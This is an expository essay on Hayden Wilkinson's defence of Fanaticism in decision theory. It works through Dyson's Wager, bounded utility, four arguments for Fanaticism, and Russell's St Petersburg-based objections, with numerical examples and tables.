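# Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defense of Fanaticism" and the St Petersburg objection

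## What Fanaticism claims, and how much intuition counts against it

Fanaticism is the thesis, in decision theory and the ethics of risk, that a chance of success, however tiny, can be better than a certain benefit, however large, if the prize is big enough. Many philosophers have found it absurd and counted it against any moral theory that implies it. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* defends it, arguing that every way of avoiding it leads to something worse. The paper appeared as a working paper in 2020 and in the journal *Ethics* in 2022.

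The paper opens with a case called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets in places with malaria, and your money would certainly prevent exactly one death. The second does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers could one day run minds that live blissful lives, and go on doing so forever. There is some minute probability, say 1 in 10^100, that your donation, and only your donation, brings this about. If you fund the research, you will almost certainly have let a person die for nothing.

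Each donation is a lottery in the technical sense, meaning a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. (A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome.) Lotteries are usually compared using expected value theory, which says that one lottery is better than another exactly when its probability-weighted sum of value is greater. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives an example with moderate numbers. One charity saves a life for certain, and another has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. The second will probably save nobody, but its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so it is the better choice on this theory.

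To apply the theory to Dyson's Wager, we also need a view about how good the outcomes are. Wilkinson works with totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all lives that ever exist. On totalism, there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, since one can always add more happy lives. If each life counts as one unit and the research has a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^103 blissful lives, its expected value is 1,000, against 1 for the bednets. Even if the bednets saved a billion lives, a large enough number of future lives would still outweigh them. Someone who cares about average rather than total welfare faces a similar wager if the prize is a single blissful life of enormous length.

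### The thesis and its neighbours

The formal statement leaves out the charities. For every probability ε above zero and every finite value v, there is some finite value V such that the risky lottery is better than the safe one:

- Risky: value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise.
- Safe: value v with probability 1.

In Fanaticism, the prize V is chosen after the probability and the sure benefit, and it can be as large as necessary but must be finite. The endless lives in Dyson's Wager make the case vivid, but the problem remains even if infinite value is impossible.

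Expected value theory entails Fanaticism, because the risky lottery has an expected value of εV, which exceeds v whenever V is above v/ε. But Fanaticism does not entail expected value theory, so rejecting that theory is not enough to avoid Fanaticism. Consider someone who scores outcomes by the square root of their value and picks the lottery with the higher expected score. Offered one life for certain or an even chance of saving three, this person takes the certain life, since half of √3 is about 0.87. Expected value theory favours the gamble, by 1.5 lives to 1. But square roots grow without limit, so this person will still give up the certain life for a 1-in-10^100 chance of saving more than 10^200. Riley Harris, in the *Summary* of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, remarks that popular theories that allow risk aversion also tend to imply Fanaticism.

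Fanaticism is still a strong claim, as Wilkinson admits. The 0 in its definition is an arbitrary point on the value scale, so it need not represent an empty world. The thesis also covers choices between worlds that are already full of happy people, or of suffering, as long as the differences in value are in the same proportions.

Before 2022 few people had accepted such verdicts. Wilkinson lists Blaise Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek, and adds that even they mostly did so only because expected value theory implies them. More people have rejected them. In the eighteenth century Jean d'Alembert and the Comte de Buffon proposed ignoring outcomes with small enough probabilities. Nick Smith adopted a version of this idea in 2014, as did Bradley Monton in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Nicholas Beckstead and Amanda Askell treated even a weak form of Fanaticism as a reductio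 of the moral theories that imply it.

Many economists, including Kenneth Arrow, preferred bounded utility, which scores outcomes for decisions under risk so that no outcome, however good, can score above a fixed ceiling. Suppose that saving n lives scores n/(n + 1,000). One life scores about 0.001, 9,000 lives score 0.9, and no number of lives reaches 1. A one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives is then worth less than 0.000001, so saving one life for certain always scores higher. A totalist can adopt such a scale and still believe that twice as many happy lives are twice as good, because the ceiling limits only how much the extra lives count in a gamble.

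Wilkinson assumes two principles. The first is transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. For example, if a 50% chance of saving ten lives is at least as good as saving four for certain, and saving four is at least as good as saving three, then the 50% chance is at least as good as saving three.

Under the other principle, Stochastic Dominance, one lottery is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. An even chance of saving twelve people therefore beats an even chance of saving ten. The principle does not rank an even chance of saving ten against a 40 percent chance of saving a hundred, because the first is more likely to save at least ten and the second is more likely to save a hundred.

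These principles extend the argument from finite prizes to Dyson's Wager. Fanaticism implies that a 1-in-10^100 chance of some finite number of blissful lives is better than saving one life for certain. Stochastic Dominance implies that the lottery is better still if the prize is infinitely many blissful lives. By transitivity, the research is better than the bednets.

The background also includes another lottery, the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and doubles with each further toss. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the expected value is (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite even though every possible prize is finite. Half the time the game pays 2, and the chance of winning 1,024 or more is only 1 in 512. Expected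 value theory nonetheless ranks playing the game above receiving any finite sum for certain.

### Two arguments for ignoring tiny chances

The St Petersburg game is the case that mainly troubled Smith. Smith argues that any sensible theory lets an agent ignore outcomes with probability 0. But real agents have limited time and cannot work out probabilities with perfect precision, so every norm of decision has to tolerate small errors in them. If agents may ignore outcomes with probability 0, then they may also ignore outcomes with probability below some small margin ε.

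This rules out Fanaticism if the margin is the same for all lotteries, as Buffon's was. Smith favours a margin that varies with the lottery and, when the lottery has finitely many outcomes, is smaller than the probability of the least likely one. Smith's version doesn't let anyone ignore the prize in the risky lottery, so it does not rule out Fanaticism.

Wilkinson objects to the fixed margin by applying tolerance to itself. The norm "You may ignore anything below ε" also contains a number, so it needs its own margin, and agents may then ignore anything below 2ε. The same reasoning applies to 2ε, and if ε is one in a million, a million such steps permit an agent to ignore everything. A second version of the reply concerns acceptable gambles. Suppose that a 10 percent chance of some prize is better than a small sure gain. Tolerance then permits the agent to accept slightly worse odds of the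 same prize, then slightly worse odds again, and eventually permits gambles that even expected value theory forbids.

A defender of Buffon could try to stop the slide at the first step by saying that the margin ε is already the allowance for error, so agents get no second allowance. But agents would then have to distinguish a probability just under ε from one just over it, and the argument starts from the premise that they lack that precision. This objection succeeds, at least against anyone who wants a fixed margin on Smith's grounds, though someone could want one on other grounds.

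Monton has other grounds. He thinks that in the St Petersburg game and Pascal's Mugging (Nick Bostrom's story of a stranger who asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward), people who maximise expected utility very probably end up "poor and on death's door", and needlessly so. He proposes discounting very small probabilities to zero, whatever is at stake.

Mortality limits a standard defence of expected value theory, which is that if you face the same gamble often enough, with independent results, your average gain will almost certainly be close to the expected value. For example, if you took Kosonen's 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people ten thousand times, you would very probably save about ten people per attempt. But nobody lives long enough to repeat a fanatical gamble until it succeeds, so a person who cares how their life actually goes has reason to decline it.

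Wilkinson finds this fairly persuasive where only the agent's own life is at stake. He replies that morality is different because how well the world goes depends on the separate choices of countless people. If they all maximise expected value, the group can have the long run that no single person can.

This reply is weaker than it looks. If eight billion people each tried a 1-in-10^100 gamble every second for a billion years, they would make fewer than 10^27 attempts, and the chance of even one success would be below 1 in 10^73. Wilkinson needs far more agents, and in a footnote he supposes that the world plausibly contains infinitely many. Even then, the averaging works only if the gambles succeed or fail independently, and in Dyson's Wager they largely do not. If the universe has the wrong structure for positronium minds, everyone who funded the research fails. Wilkinson does not present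 the reply as decisive, and he grants that an agent might reasonably care more about the good they actually do than about the policy of the whole group.

### The intuition itself

Wilkinson suspects that more people reject Fanaticism because they simply find it unbelievable than because of either argument. It seems crazy to give up a certain good for a 1 in 10^100 chance of a greater one, and he says he shares this intuition. But he thinks we should not trust it, because people are bad at probability. They commit the gambler's fallacy, neglect base rates, and often treat a small chance as no chance. He cites three studies of this last error, but the findings of two are less clear-cut than his summary of them.

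The first is about fingerprints. He says jurors are as likely to convict when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in 1,000,000. In *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018) gave a nationally representative sample of jury-eligible adults a hypothetical robbery case in which a fingerprint examiner either declared a match outright or gave the probability of a match. The participants then rated how likely it was that the defendant had left the prints and had committed the crime. Their ratings were much the same for an outright match and for strong probabilistic evidence. They gave lower ratings when the probabilistic evidence was weaker, but otherwise did not distinguish between the match probabilities.

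Wilkinson relies for surgery on Gurmankin Levy and Baron's 2005 article about the judgments of doctors and laypeople, *How bad is a 10% chance of losing a toe?* He reports that many respondents considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

The most important study here is McClelland, Schulze and Coursey's *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), which ran two experiments with real money. In the first, people bid for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1 percent to 90 percent. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1 percent, where the expected loss is four cents. At that probability, some subjects bid zero and others bid much more than the insurance was worth. The second experiment raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1 percent, and the split persisted through 50 rounds of practice. Wilkinson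 reports that subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss, but the largest loss was $40 and only some subjects bid zero.

Later work with higher stakes supports the same conclusion. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) found in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* that many people would pay nothing to insure against very unlikely losses, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people who neglect probability often overreact to frightening but remote dangers. But in a hurricane-insurance experiment that Kunreuther and Pauly describe in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, 63 percent of participants behaved consistently with expected utility theory, whether or not they were using it.

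This complicates Wilkinson's case. If people's only mistake were to round small chances down to zero, correcting it would make Fanaticism look better. But someone who overpays to escape a 1 percent risk is making the opposite mistake, and correcting that would make a tiny chance of an enormous prize look less attractive. So the studies give us a reason to distrust our reactions to small probabilities, but they don't show whether correcting those reactions would favor Fanaticism or count against it.

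Our reasons for taking 1 percent risks seriously also may not extend to chances of 1 in 10^100. We know that it is foolish to ignore 1 percent risks because they come true: if you run one every day for a year, your chance of escaping harm is under 3 percent. Nobody has ever been harmed by ignoring a 1-in-10^100 chance, and nobody is likely to be. To call ignoring such chances an error, we need a theory of how they ought to count, which is what is in dispute. People may also treat the two ranges differently. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) describes evidence that people give low probabilities too much weight but ignore extremely low ones.

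An opponent of Fanaticism can therefore agree that we should take 1 percent risks seriously. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, well above the probabilities in dispute. We think it sensible to buckle up even for a single drive, where the risk is far smaller, but the essay suggests seeing this as part of a general habit that reduces the lifetime risk. On this view, buckling up does not commit anyone to large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance at a prize.

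Distrust of intuitions about probability is also hard to confine to those that count against Fanaticism. Wilkinson relies on such intuitions when he calls Stochastic Dominance "overwhelmingly plausible", and one of his four positive arguments starts from the appeal of accepting a slightly lower probability of winning for a vastly larger prize. He could answer that these intuitions concern general principles, or odds we can grasp, and do not depend on how small a particular number feels. That distinction is fair and probably protects Stochastic Dominance. It does less to protect the argument from the appealing trade, which repeats the trade until the odds are as tiny as those in Dyson's Wager. At those odds, our sense that the trade is good is no better tested than our sense that the wager is mad.

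## Four arguments that rejecting Fanaticism costs more

### Trading away a little probability at a time

Wilkinson gives four arguments for Fanaticism. None of them assumes expected value theory, and he thinks they get stronger as they go. The first, which comes from Nicholas Beckstead, works by repeating an appealing trade.

Suppose one lottery saves one life for certain, and another saves 10^10 lives with probability 0.999999 and otherwise saves nobody. Trading the first for the second seems excellent, and so does multiplying the probability by 0.999999 again to raise the prize to 10^(10^10) lives. The trades can continue, each cutting the probability by the same factor and vastly raising the prize. After about 13.8 million trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, and after about 230 million it is below 1 in 10^100. If every trade is an improvement, then by transitivity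 the last lottery is better than saving one life for certain.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell this as a story about a devil at your deathbed. You hold a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. An hour and 50,000 trades later, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night. They treat the story as a paradox, not as a proof of Fanaticism. A theory can be "reckless", their word for accepting Fanaticism; it can be "timid", so that some tiny losses of probability outweigh any increase in the prize; or it can give up transitivity.

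Wilkinson calls the principle behind the trades Minimal Trade-Offs. According to this principle, there is some ratio r below 1 such that, for any prize and any probability p, a large enough increase in the prize makes up for cutting its probability from p to r × p. In the example, r is 0.999999.

The argument is weakest in requiring one ratio to work for every prize. Someone could accept a milder principle, that for each lottery there is some cut in probability, perhaps a very small one, that a bigger prize would make up for. Wilkinson's appeal to intuition, that "we can always make at least some trade-off between probability and value", supports the milder principle just as well. But the milder principle doesn't lead to Fanaticism, because the acceptable cuts may shrink. The probability could fall from 3/4 to 5/8, then to 9/16, then to 17/32, and so on forever without falling below 1/2.

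On the bounded utility scale from the previous section, n/(n + 1,000), saving 9,000 lives scores 0.9, so a larger prize can make up for any cut in probability of less than 10 percent. Saving 999,000 lives scores 0.999, so the cut must be less than 0.1 percent. A person who uses this scale accepts the first trade in Wilkinson's sequence but declines the second, because ten billion lives already score so close to 1 that no prize can make up for losing another millionth of the probability.

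It is odd for a totalist to turn down 10^(10^10) lives on those grounds. Still, Wilkinson concedes that denying Minimal Trade-Offs has no obvious drawback except that it clashes with intuition, and that a critic may find this easier to accept than Fanaticism. He therefore needs arguments that don't rely on weighing one intuition against another.

### Doubling the stakes

His next argument uses Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying every value in two lotteries by the same positive number leaves their ranking unchanged. If a 90 percent chance of saving two lives is better than saving one for certain, then a 90 percent chance of saving 20 is better than saving 10 for certain. Someone can accept Scale Independence without accepting expected value theory. The person in the previous section who scores outcomes by their square roots obeys it, because multiplying every value by 100 multiplies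 every score by 10.

Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects Fanaticism must either give up Scale Independence or let rankings depend on arbitrarily small differences in probability. Suppose that no prize at some probability ε, however large, is better than a guaranteed benefit v. This leaves open whether a large enough prize at ε could be better than a guaranteed benefit smaller than v.

Perhaps an ε chance of some large prize is better than a certain benefit of v/10. Multiplying both values by ten raises the certain benefit to v, and by assumption no prize at probability ε is better than that. The ranking therefore changes with scale alone, which violates Scale Independence.

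This happens with bounded utility. Suppose that an outcome of value x scores 1 − 2^(−x). A guaranteed value of 1 scores 0.5, and a 0.9 chance of 2 scores 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the gamble is better. If both values are multiplied by ten, the guaranteed 10 is better, because it scores 0.999 and a 0.9 chance of 20 scores just under 0.9.

Wilkinson thinks this is a serious fault for two reasons. One is that, for a totalist, the hundredth life adds as much value as the first. Defenders of bounded utility can accept that, since their ceiling applies only to gambles. His better reason is that totalism, as he understands it, has no special unit or zero point. We could just as well represent outcomes worth 1 and 2 as worth 10 and 20. If our choice between lotteries depends on which numbers we use, it relies on a fact about the outcomes that our theory of value does not include.

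A critic could reply that one happy life is a natural unit and a world with no lives is a natural zero. Wilkinson answers that a version of totalism with a built-in unit is less simple, and that he knows of no independent reason to adopt it. He is probably right, but these drawbacks are mild compared with accepting Dyson's Wager.

Alternatively, a critic can say that an ε chance of any prize at all is no better than even the smallest certain benefit. This is compatible with Scale Independence, but it creates a cliff. Choose a series of probabilities running from ε up to 1, as close together as you like. Somewhere in the series there must be two neighbours, p and the slightly higher q, such that no prize with probability p is better than any benefit with probability q. Otherwise we could get from certainty down to ε by a series of improvements, scaling up the prizes as we went. Wilkinson illustrates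 the cliff with four lotteries:

- L0: nothing, for certain.
- L1: a value of 10^(10^10) with probability p.
- L2: a minute benefit with probability q.
- L3: a value of 10^(10^10) with probability q.

L1 is no better than L2, even though L1 is almost the same as L3 and L2 is barely better than L0. So, starting from L3, losing a tiny amount of probability is at least as bad as losing nearly the whole prize.

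Theories that ignore small probabilities can keep Scale Independence, but they let a tiny difference in probability outweigh any difference in value. Suppose you ignore any outcome with a probability below one in a million, except to break ties, and otherwise maximise expected value. Your rankings will never depend on scale. But you will prefer a one-in-a-million chance of curing a headache to a 0.999999-in-a-million chance of saving 10^(10^10) lives. Like Buffon, you will also have trouble telling which side of the threshold a probability falls on.

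One might object that Fanaticism also has a sharp cutoff, at zero, since raising a probability from zero to almost nothing can turn a worthless option into the best one. Wilkinson replies that no chance and some chance differ in kind, whereas p and q differ only in degree. He adds that, for any finite prize, there is generally some probability above zero at which a fanatic can safely ignore it, so the fanatic never needs unlimited precision. The second reply seems stronger to me, and it makes thresholds seem worse than bounded utility.

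### Ancient Egypt

Jeff McMahan (in 1981) and Parfit (in 1984) raised the Egyptology objection against averageism, the view that an outcome's value is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On this view, whether it is good to create a person depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their welfare affects whether the new life would raise or lower the average. This seems absurd. Totalists avoid this implication because a new life adds the same amount to total welfare whatever happened in Egypt. Wilkinson argues that totalists who reject Fanaticism face the problem again when they compare lotteries.

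They can get it back most directly by denying Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known value to every outcome of two lotteries leaves their ranking unchanged. On the earlier scale, where n lives score n/(n + 1,000), saving 1,000 lives for certain scores 0.5 and a 60 percent chance of saving 3,000 scores 0.45, so the certain option is better. If we then learn that there were 10,000 happy lives in ancient Egypt and add them to every outcome, the certain option scores 0.917 and the gamble 0.921. The gamble is now better, even though neither option affects those 10,000 lives.

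Not every bounded scale has this defect. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, discusses one that ranks lotteries in the same way as 1 − 2^(−x). Adding b to every outcome multiplies each outcome's distance from the ceiling by 2^(−b), so no ranking changes. But if we extend the scale to negative values, the scores fall without limit. An outcome of −10, for example, scores −1,023. A critic who uses this scale therefore avoids Fanaticism about prizes but accepts it about disasters, because a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome is then worse than a large certain loss.

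Suppose, then, that a critic accepts Background Independence, so that known facts about Egypt make no difference. Uncertainty about Egypt still can. Let the options be a certain benefit of 1 and a 10 percent chance of 100. (Ten percent is much too likely to count as fanatical, but it keeps the numbers readable, so imagine a critic who thinks that this gamble is no better than the certain benefit.) Let B be the unknown value of what happened in ancient Egypt, and let it be independent of how the gamble turns out. Suppose that B follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially in both directions, centred on 0 with a scale of 10. A totalist has to compare the options by the total value of the world, with B included:

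| Total value of at least | Probability with the certain 1 | Probability with the 10% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.726 | 0.727 |
| 0 | 0.548 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.203 | 0.266 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.103 |

The gamble is more likely to reach every level, including these. So it is better by Stochastic Dominance, whatever anyone thinks about risk.

The chance of reaching a total of at least 0 illustrates why. The certain benefit makes a difference only if B falls short of 0 by no more than 1, while the gamble makes a difference if B falls short by up to 100, but only one time in ten. B is spread out enough for the gamble's wider range to matter more. Choosing the gamble adds 0.1 × P(−100 ≤ B < −1), about 0.045, to the chance of reaching at least 0 and subtracts 0.9 × P(−1 ≤ B < 0), about 0.043.

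In general, with a certain benefit v and a prize V at probability ε, the gamble stochastically dominates if, for every level u,

ε × P(u − V ≤ B < u − v) ≥ (1 − ε) × P(u − v ≤ B < u),

with the left side strictly greater for at least one u. A Laplace distribution with a scale of at least v/ε satisfies this as long as V is large enough. In the example, v/ε is exactly 10. One sentence in the 2022 article, commenting on a graph, has the certain option dominating. That is a slip, and Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, a later paper, has it the right way round.

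The result rests on a theorem from Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019). Before adding the background, Tarsney compares how likely two lotteries are to reach each level of value, then divides the sum of one lottery's advantages across all levels by the sum of its disadvantages. If this ratio is greater than the largest factor by which the background's probability density changes over a span as wide as the range of prizes, that lottery dominates once we include the background.

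In the example, the gamble's advantages add up to 9.9 and its disadvantages to 0.9, a ratio of 11. Over a span of 100, the density of B changes by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, so the theorem does not apply. But the theorem's condition is sufficient, not necessary, and direct calculation shows that the gamble dominates. If the scale were 42, the factor would be below 11 and the theorem would guarantee this result.

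These effects can be strong even with modest uncertainty. Tarsney considers an act with a 50 percent chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. Expected value theory favours the act when p is above 0.25. If your uncertainty about the background value follows a Laplace distribution, and you are 95 percent sure that the value lies within a particular range 1,000 lives wide, Stochastic Dominance alone favours the act when p is above about 0.2523.

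Tarsney's aim was nearly the opposite of Wilkinson's. He wanted to explain why we should take ordinary good gambles but remain free to decline extreme ones. He proved that, against any given background, no prize can make a gamble dominant if the chance of winning it is too small. For a gamble with a 1-in-10^100 chance of success to dominate saving one life, a Laplace background would need a scale of about 10^100 lives.

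Ancient Egypt is a poor source of such uncertainty. If you are sure that its history was no worse than some floor, the certain option guarantees a total at least 1 above that floor and the gamble doesn't, so the gamble cannot dominate. Wilkinson grants that we may know enough about Egypt to avoid the problem there. He points to Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets makes long shots dominate at probabilities down to 1 in 10^9, and perhaps much lower. If that is right, we will have to accept many gambles that look fanatical even if we reject Fanaticism. And even if nobody has the right kind of uncertainty about Egypt, a theory of how to rank lotteries should give sensible answers for someone who does.

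### The Indus Valley

Wilkinson's last argument adds the possibility of learning the value of B, which now stands for the unknown value of what happened in the Indus Valley civilisation. That civilisation lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE, and archaeologists know less about it than about Egypt. As before, the critic must rank the 10 percent chance of 100 above the certain 1.

Now suppose that years of digging would reveal the exact value, b. Once the critic knows b, it is just a constant added to every outcome. By Background Independence, the critic must then compare the options as if the Indus Valley did not exist, and will conclude that the gamble is no better, whatever b turns out to be. The critic therefore prefers the gamble today while knowing that any possible discovery would remove that preference. Wilkinson asks why the critic can't skip the digging and drop the preference now,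 but doing so would violate Stochastic Dominance.

The critic violates a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection: if one lottery would be no better than another whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, then it is no better now. Someone who violates it can choose the option they judge better, even though they are certain to find it no better once they research the question.

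I think this is the most uncomfortable of the four results, because the critic's own future judgments count against the present one. It is most uncomfortable for a critic who thinks the gamble is worse than the certain benefit and so expects to regret the choice whatever the research shows. A critic who thinks neither option is better, but also that the two aren't equally good, expects only to lose a reason for choosing the gamble. But the argument depends on Negative Reflection, and Russell uses St Petersburg games to show that this principle causes problems for Fanaticism too.

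### The price of each escape

The four arguments put pressure on different principles:

| Argument | What a critic of Fanaticism must give up |
|---|---|
| Continuum | Minimal Trade-Offs |
| Scale | Either Scale Independence, or the view that a sliver of probability can't matter as much as nearly the whole prize |
| Egyptology | The view that uncertainty about unaffected events is irrelevant; without Background Independence, known facts about those events matter too |
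| Indology | Either Background Independence or Negative Reflection |

A critic could instead reject transitivity, which would block the continuum and scale arguments. They could also reject Stochastic Dominance, since the Egyptology argument from uncertainty and the Indology argument depend on it. Few critics want to reject either principle.

No view that rejects Fanaticism falls to all four arguments, and different views give up different principles. Someone who scores n lives as n/(n + 1,000) gives up Minimal Trade-Offs, Scale Independence and Background Independence, but keeps Negative Reflection, which, as Russell notes, holds for anyone who maximises expected utility on a bounded scale. Someone who ignores probabilities below a fixed threshold also gives up Minimal Trade-Offs, but can keep Scale Independence and Background Independence. If they also accept Stochastic Dominance, they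 must give up Negative Reflection.

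## The St Petersburg objection and Wilkinson's reply

Fanaticism concerns a single prize at long odds, but anyone who accepts it must also deal with lotteries like the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many possible prizes. Wilkinson gives the game little attention in his 2022 article, though he points out in two notes that Smith's way of ignoring small probabilities can avoid counterintuitive conclusions about the game without ruling out Fanaticism. Bottomley and Williamson replied to the article in the same journal with *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024). Russell developed the objection based on St Petersburg games, building on results by others.

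Under Smith's proposal, if you ignore every prize in the game with a probability below one in a million, nineteen prizes remain. Each adds 1 to the expected value, so the game is worth about 19.

However, this solution can lead to violations of Stochastic Dominance. Consider a shortened game that stops after 100 tosses and pays nothing if no toss lands heads. It has finitely many prizes, so Smith doesn't let you ignore any of them, and it keeps its full expected value of 100. The unlimited game stochastically dominates it, because it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Yet anyone who uses Smith's permission to ignore enough of the unlimited game's prizes will rank it below the shortened one.

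### How Fanaticism leads back to the game

Someone who accepts both Fanaticism and Stochastic Dominance can't avoid such games. Beckstead and Thomas showed how to build one from Fanaticism, and Russell gives a short recipe in a 2021 draft of his paper. The first prize is 0. The second is large enough that a 1/4 chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, the third is large enough that a 1/8 chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. Fanaticism guarantees that a large enough finite prize exists at every step. The player then tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins the nth prize if that takes n tosses.

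For someone who maximises expected value, the prizes could be 0, 1, 16, 512, 32,768 and so on. The game's 1/16 chance of winning 512 is worth 32, which is more than the previous prize of 16. By Stochastic Dominance, the whole game is better than that chance alone, because it adds chances of other prizes. By transitivity, the game is better than 16 for certain, and the same reasoning applies to every other prize. This makes it a generalised St Petersburg game, meaning any lottery with only finite prizes that is better than getting any one of them for certain.

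The ordinary game doesn't always qualify. The person who scores outcomes by their square roots gives it an expected score of about 2.41, the same score as a certain 5.83, so they prefer the prize of 8 to the game. With this kind of risk aversion, the prizes only have to grow faster. If they are 4, 16, 64 and so on, their scores are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected score is infinite.

### The case against Separability

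Background Independence lets us ignore known facts about distant events. Separability extends this to distant events we are uncertain about, so adding the same unaffected lottery to two lotteries leaves their ranking unchanged. Beckstead and Thomas use this idea to argue for Fanaticism.

Suppose that lottery X creates a million happy lives with probability 0.98, and lottery Y creates ten with probability 0.01, in circumstances where X would create none. X is clearly better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy contains ten happy lives in the circumstances where X would succeed, and none otherwise. If we include the galaxy, X gives a 0.98 chance of 1,000,010 lives and Y gives a 0.99 chance of ten. By Separability, X is still better, so a larger prize has made up for losing one percentage point of probability. Repeating such trades in small enough steps leads to Fanaticism, as in the continuum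 argument.

But Separability conflicts with Stochastic Dominance. Russell credits the result to Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009), and its application to population ethics to Zach Goodsell (2021). One version of the proof uses an extra coin. Lottery H offers the St Petersburg game if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Lottery T does the reverse. H and T give the same probabilities of the same prizes, so they are equally good.

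We can now add H to both H and T, using the same coin. H + H gives double the game's payoff on heads and nothing on tails. T + H gives the game's payoff once, however the coin lands.

| Probability | Total from H + H | Total from T + H |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 16 |

The totals keep matching throughout, so T + H is better by Stochastic Dominance, whereas Separability implies that the two prospects are equally good.

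This proof assumes only that total value is what matters and that a game with unlimited prizes is possible. Because it doesn't assume Fanaticism, totalists who reject Fanaticism lose Separability as well. The proof therefore removes an argument for Fanaticism but doesn't refute it.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane concluded that two lotteries with the same probabilities of the same prizes need not be equally good. Russell finds this untenable, because it could then matter morally which coin tosses decide the prizes. Another option is to apply Separability only when the added lottery has finitely many outcomes. This version is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and still supports Fanaticism. But the reason to accept it is presumably that unaffected events are irrelevant, which supports the unrestricted version equally well. Beckstead and Thomas had suggested that modest violations of Separability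 might be tolerable. Russell answers that once the general principle has failed, we should have less trust in our intuitions about particular applications of it.

### Regret whatever happens

Russell's objection to the Indology argument concerns Negative Reflection, the no-regret principle the argument relies on. The objection uses two independent games, X and Y, built from the recipe above. X yields 0, 1, 16, 512 and so on, depending on when its coin first lands heads. Y uses its own coin and starts one place later in the list, yielding 1, 16, 512, 32,768 and so on. Y is better than X by Stochastic Dominance.

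Suppose you learn how Y turned out before anyone plays X. If Y's coin first landed heads on the third toss, Y pays 512. X is better than any of its own prizes, and 512 is one of them, so you would rather have X. The same is true whatever Y pays. By Negative Reflection, Y is therefore no better than X before you learn the result, which contradicts Stochastic Dominance.

Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection together therefore rule out Fanaticism. The Indology argument used both to establish Fanaticism, so its premises contradict one another. Wilkinson had criticized opponents of Fanaticism for holding a preference that they would abandon whatever they learned. Fanatics are in a worse position, because they will exchange X for Y knowing that they will want X back whatever the outcome of Y.

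A fanatic might reply that Negative Reflection is suspect anyway, because it conflicts with the common view that some goods are incomparable. Russell's example is a choice between a wilderness hike and a moving one-person show. Perhaps neither is better, and adding a free sticker to the hike doesn't change that. Compare two lotteries on a coin toss:

- A: the hike with a sticker on heads, the show on tails.
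- B: the show on heads, the hike on tails.

A gives the same chances of a hike and a show as B, plus a chance of a sticker, so A is better by Stochastic Dominance. Yet A is no better than B whether the coin lands heads or tails.

This reply doesn't save Fanaticism. Under a related principle, Positive Reflection, if A would be at least as good as B whatever the answer, then A is at least as good as B now. This principle is compatible with incomparable goods. Applied to the two games, it implies that X is at least as good as Y, and the same contradiction follows.

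Russell also argues for Positive Reflection from the value of information. Someone might commit to taking an offer only if, once they know more, taking it is at least as good as leaving it. This commitment should be no worse than simply leaving the offer, since it amounts to choosing well with more information. But if Positive Reflection fails, the commitment can be worse.

### Russell's ways out

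Russell lists four options that keep both Stochastic Dominance and transitivity. One also keeps a weaker sure-thing principle, which supports the same reasoning as Positive Reflection when a question has finitely many answers, but not when it has infinitely many.

| Way out | What happens to Fanaticism | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Positive or Negative Reflection | It is false | Either known facts about distant events matter, or a region of the universe can run out of room for more value |
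| Reject both, but keep the finite sure-thing principle | It holds for prizes or for disasters, unless we accept one of the costs in the row above | The arguments for the finite principle support the rejected ones too |
| Reject the finite principle as well | The question stays open | Regret and harmful information arise even in simple cases |
| Deny that an even chance of a good or a bad outcome must be good, bad or neutral | It can be false, but fanatical gambles need not be worse than safe options | Many lotteries have no ranking |

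A totalist can't accept a limit on how much value a region can contain, because on totalism enough happy lives far away always make up for a loss nearby. A totalist who keeps either reflection principle must therefore give up Background Independence.

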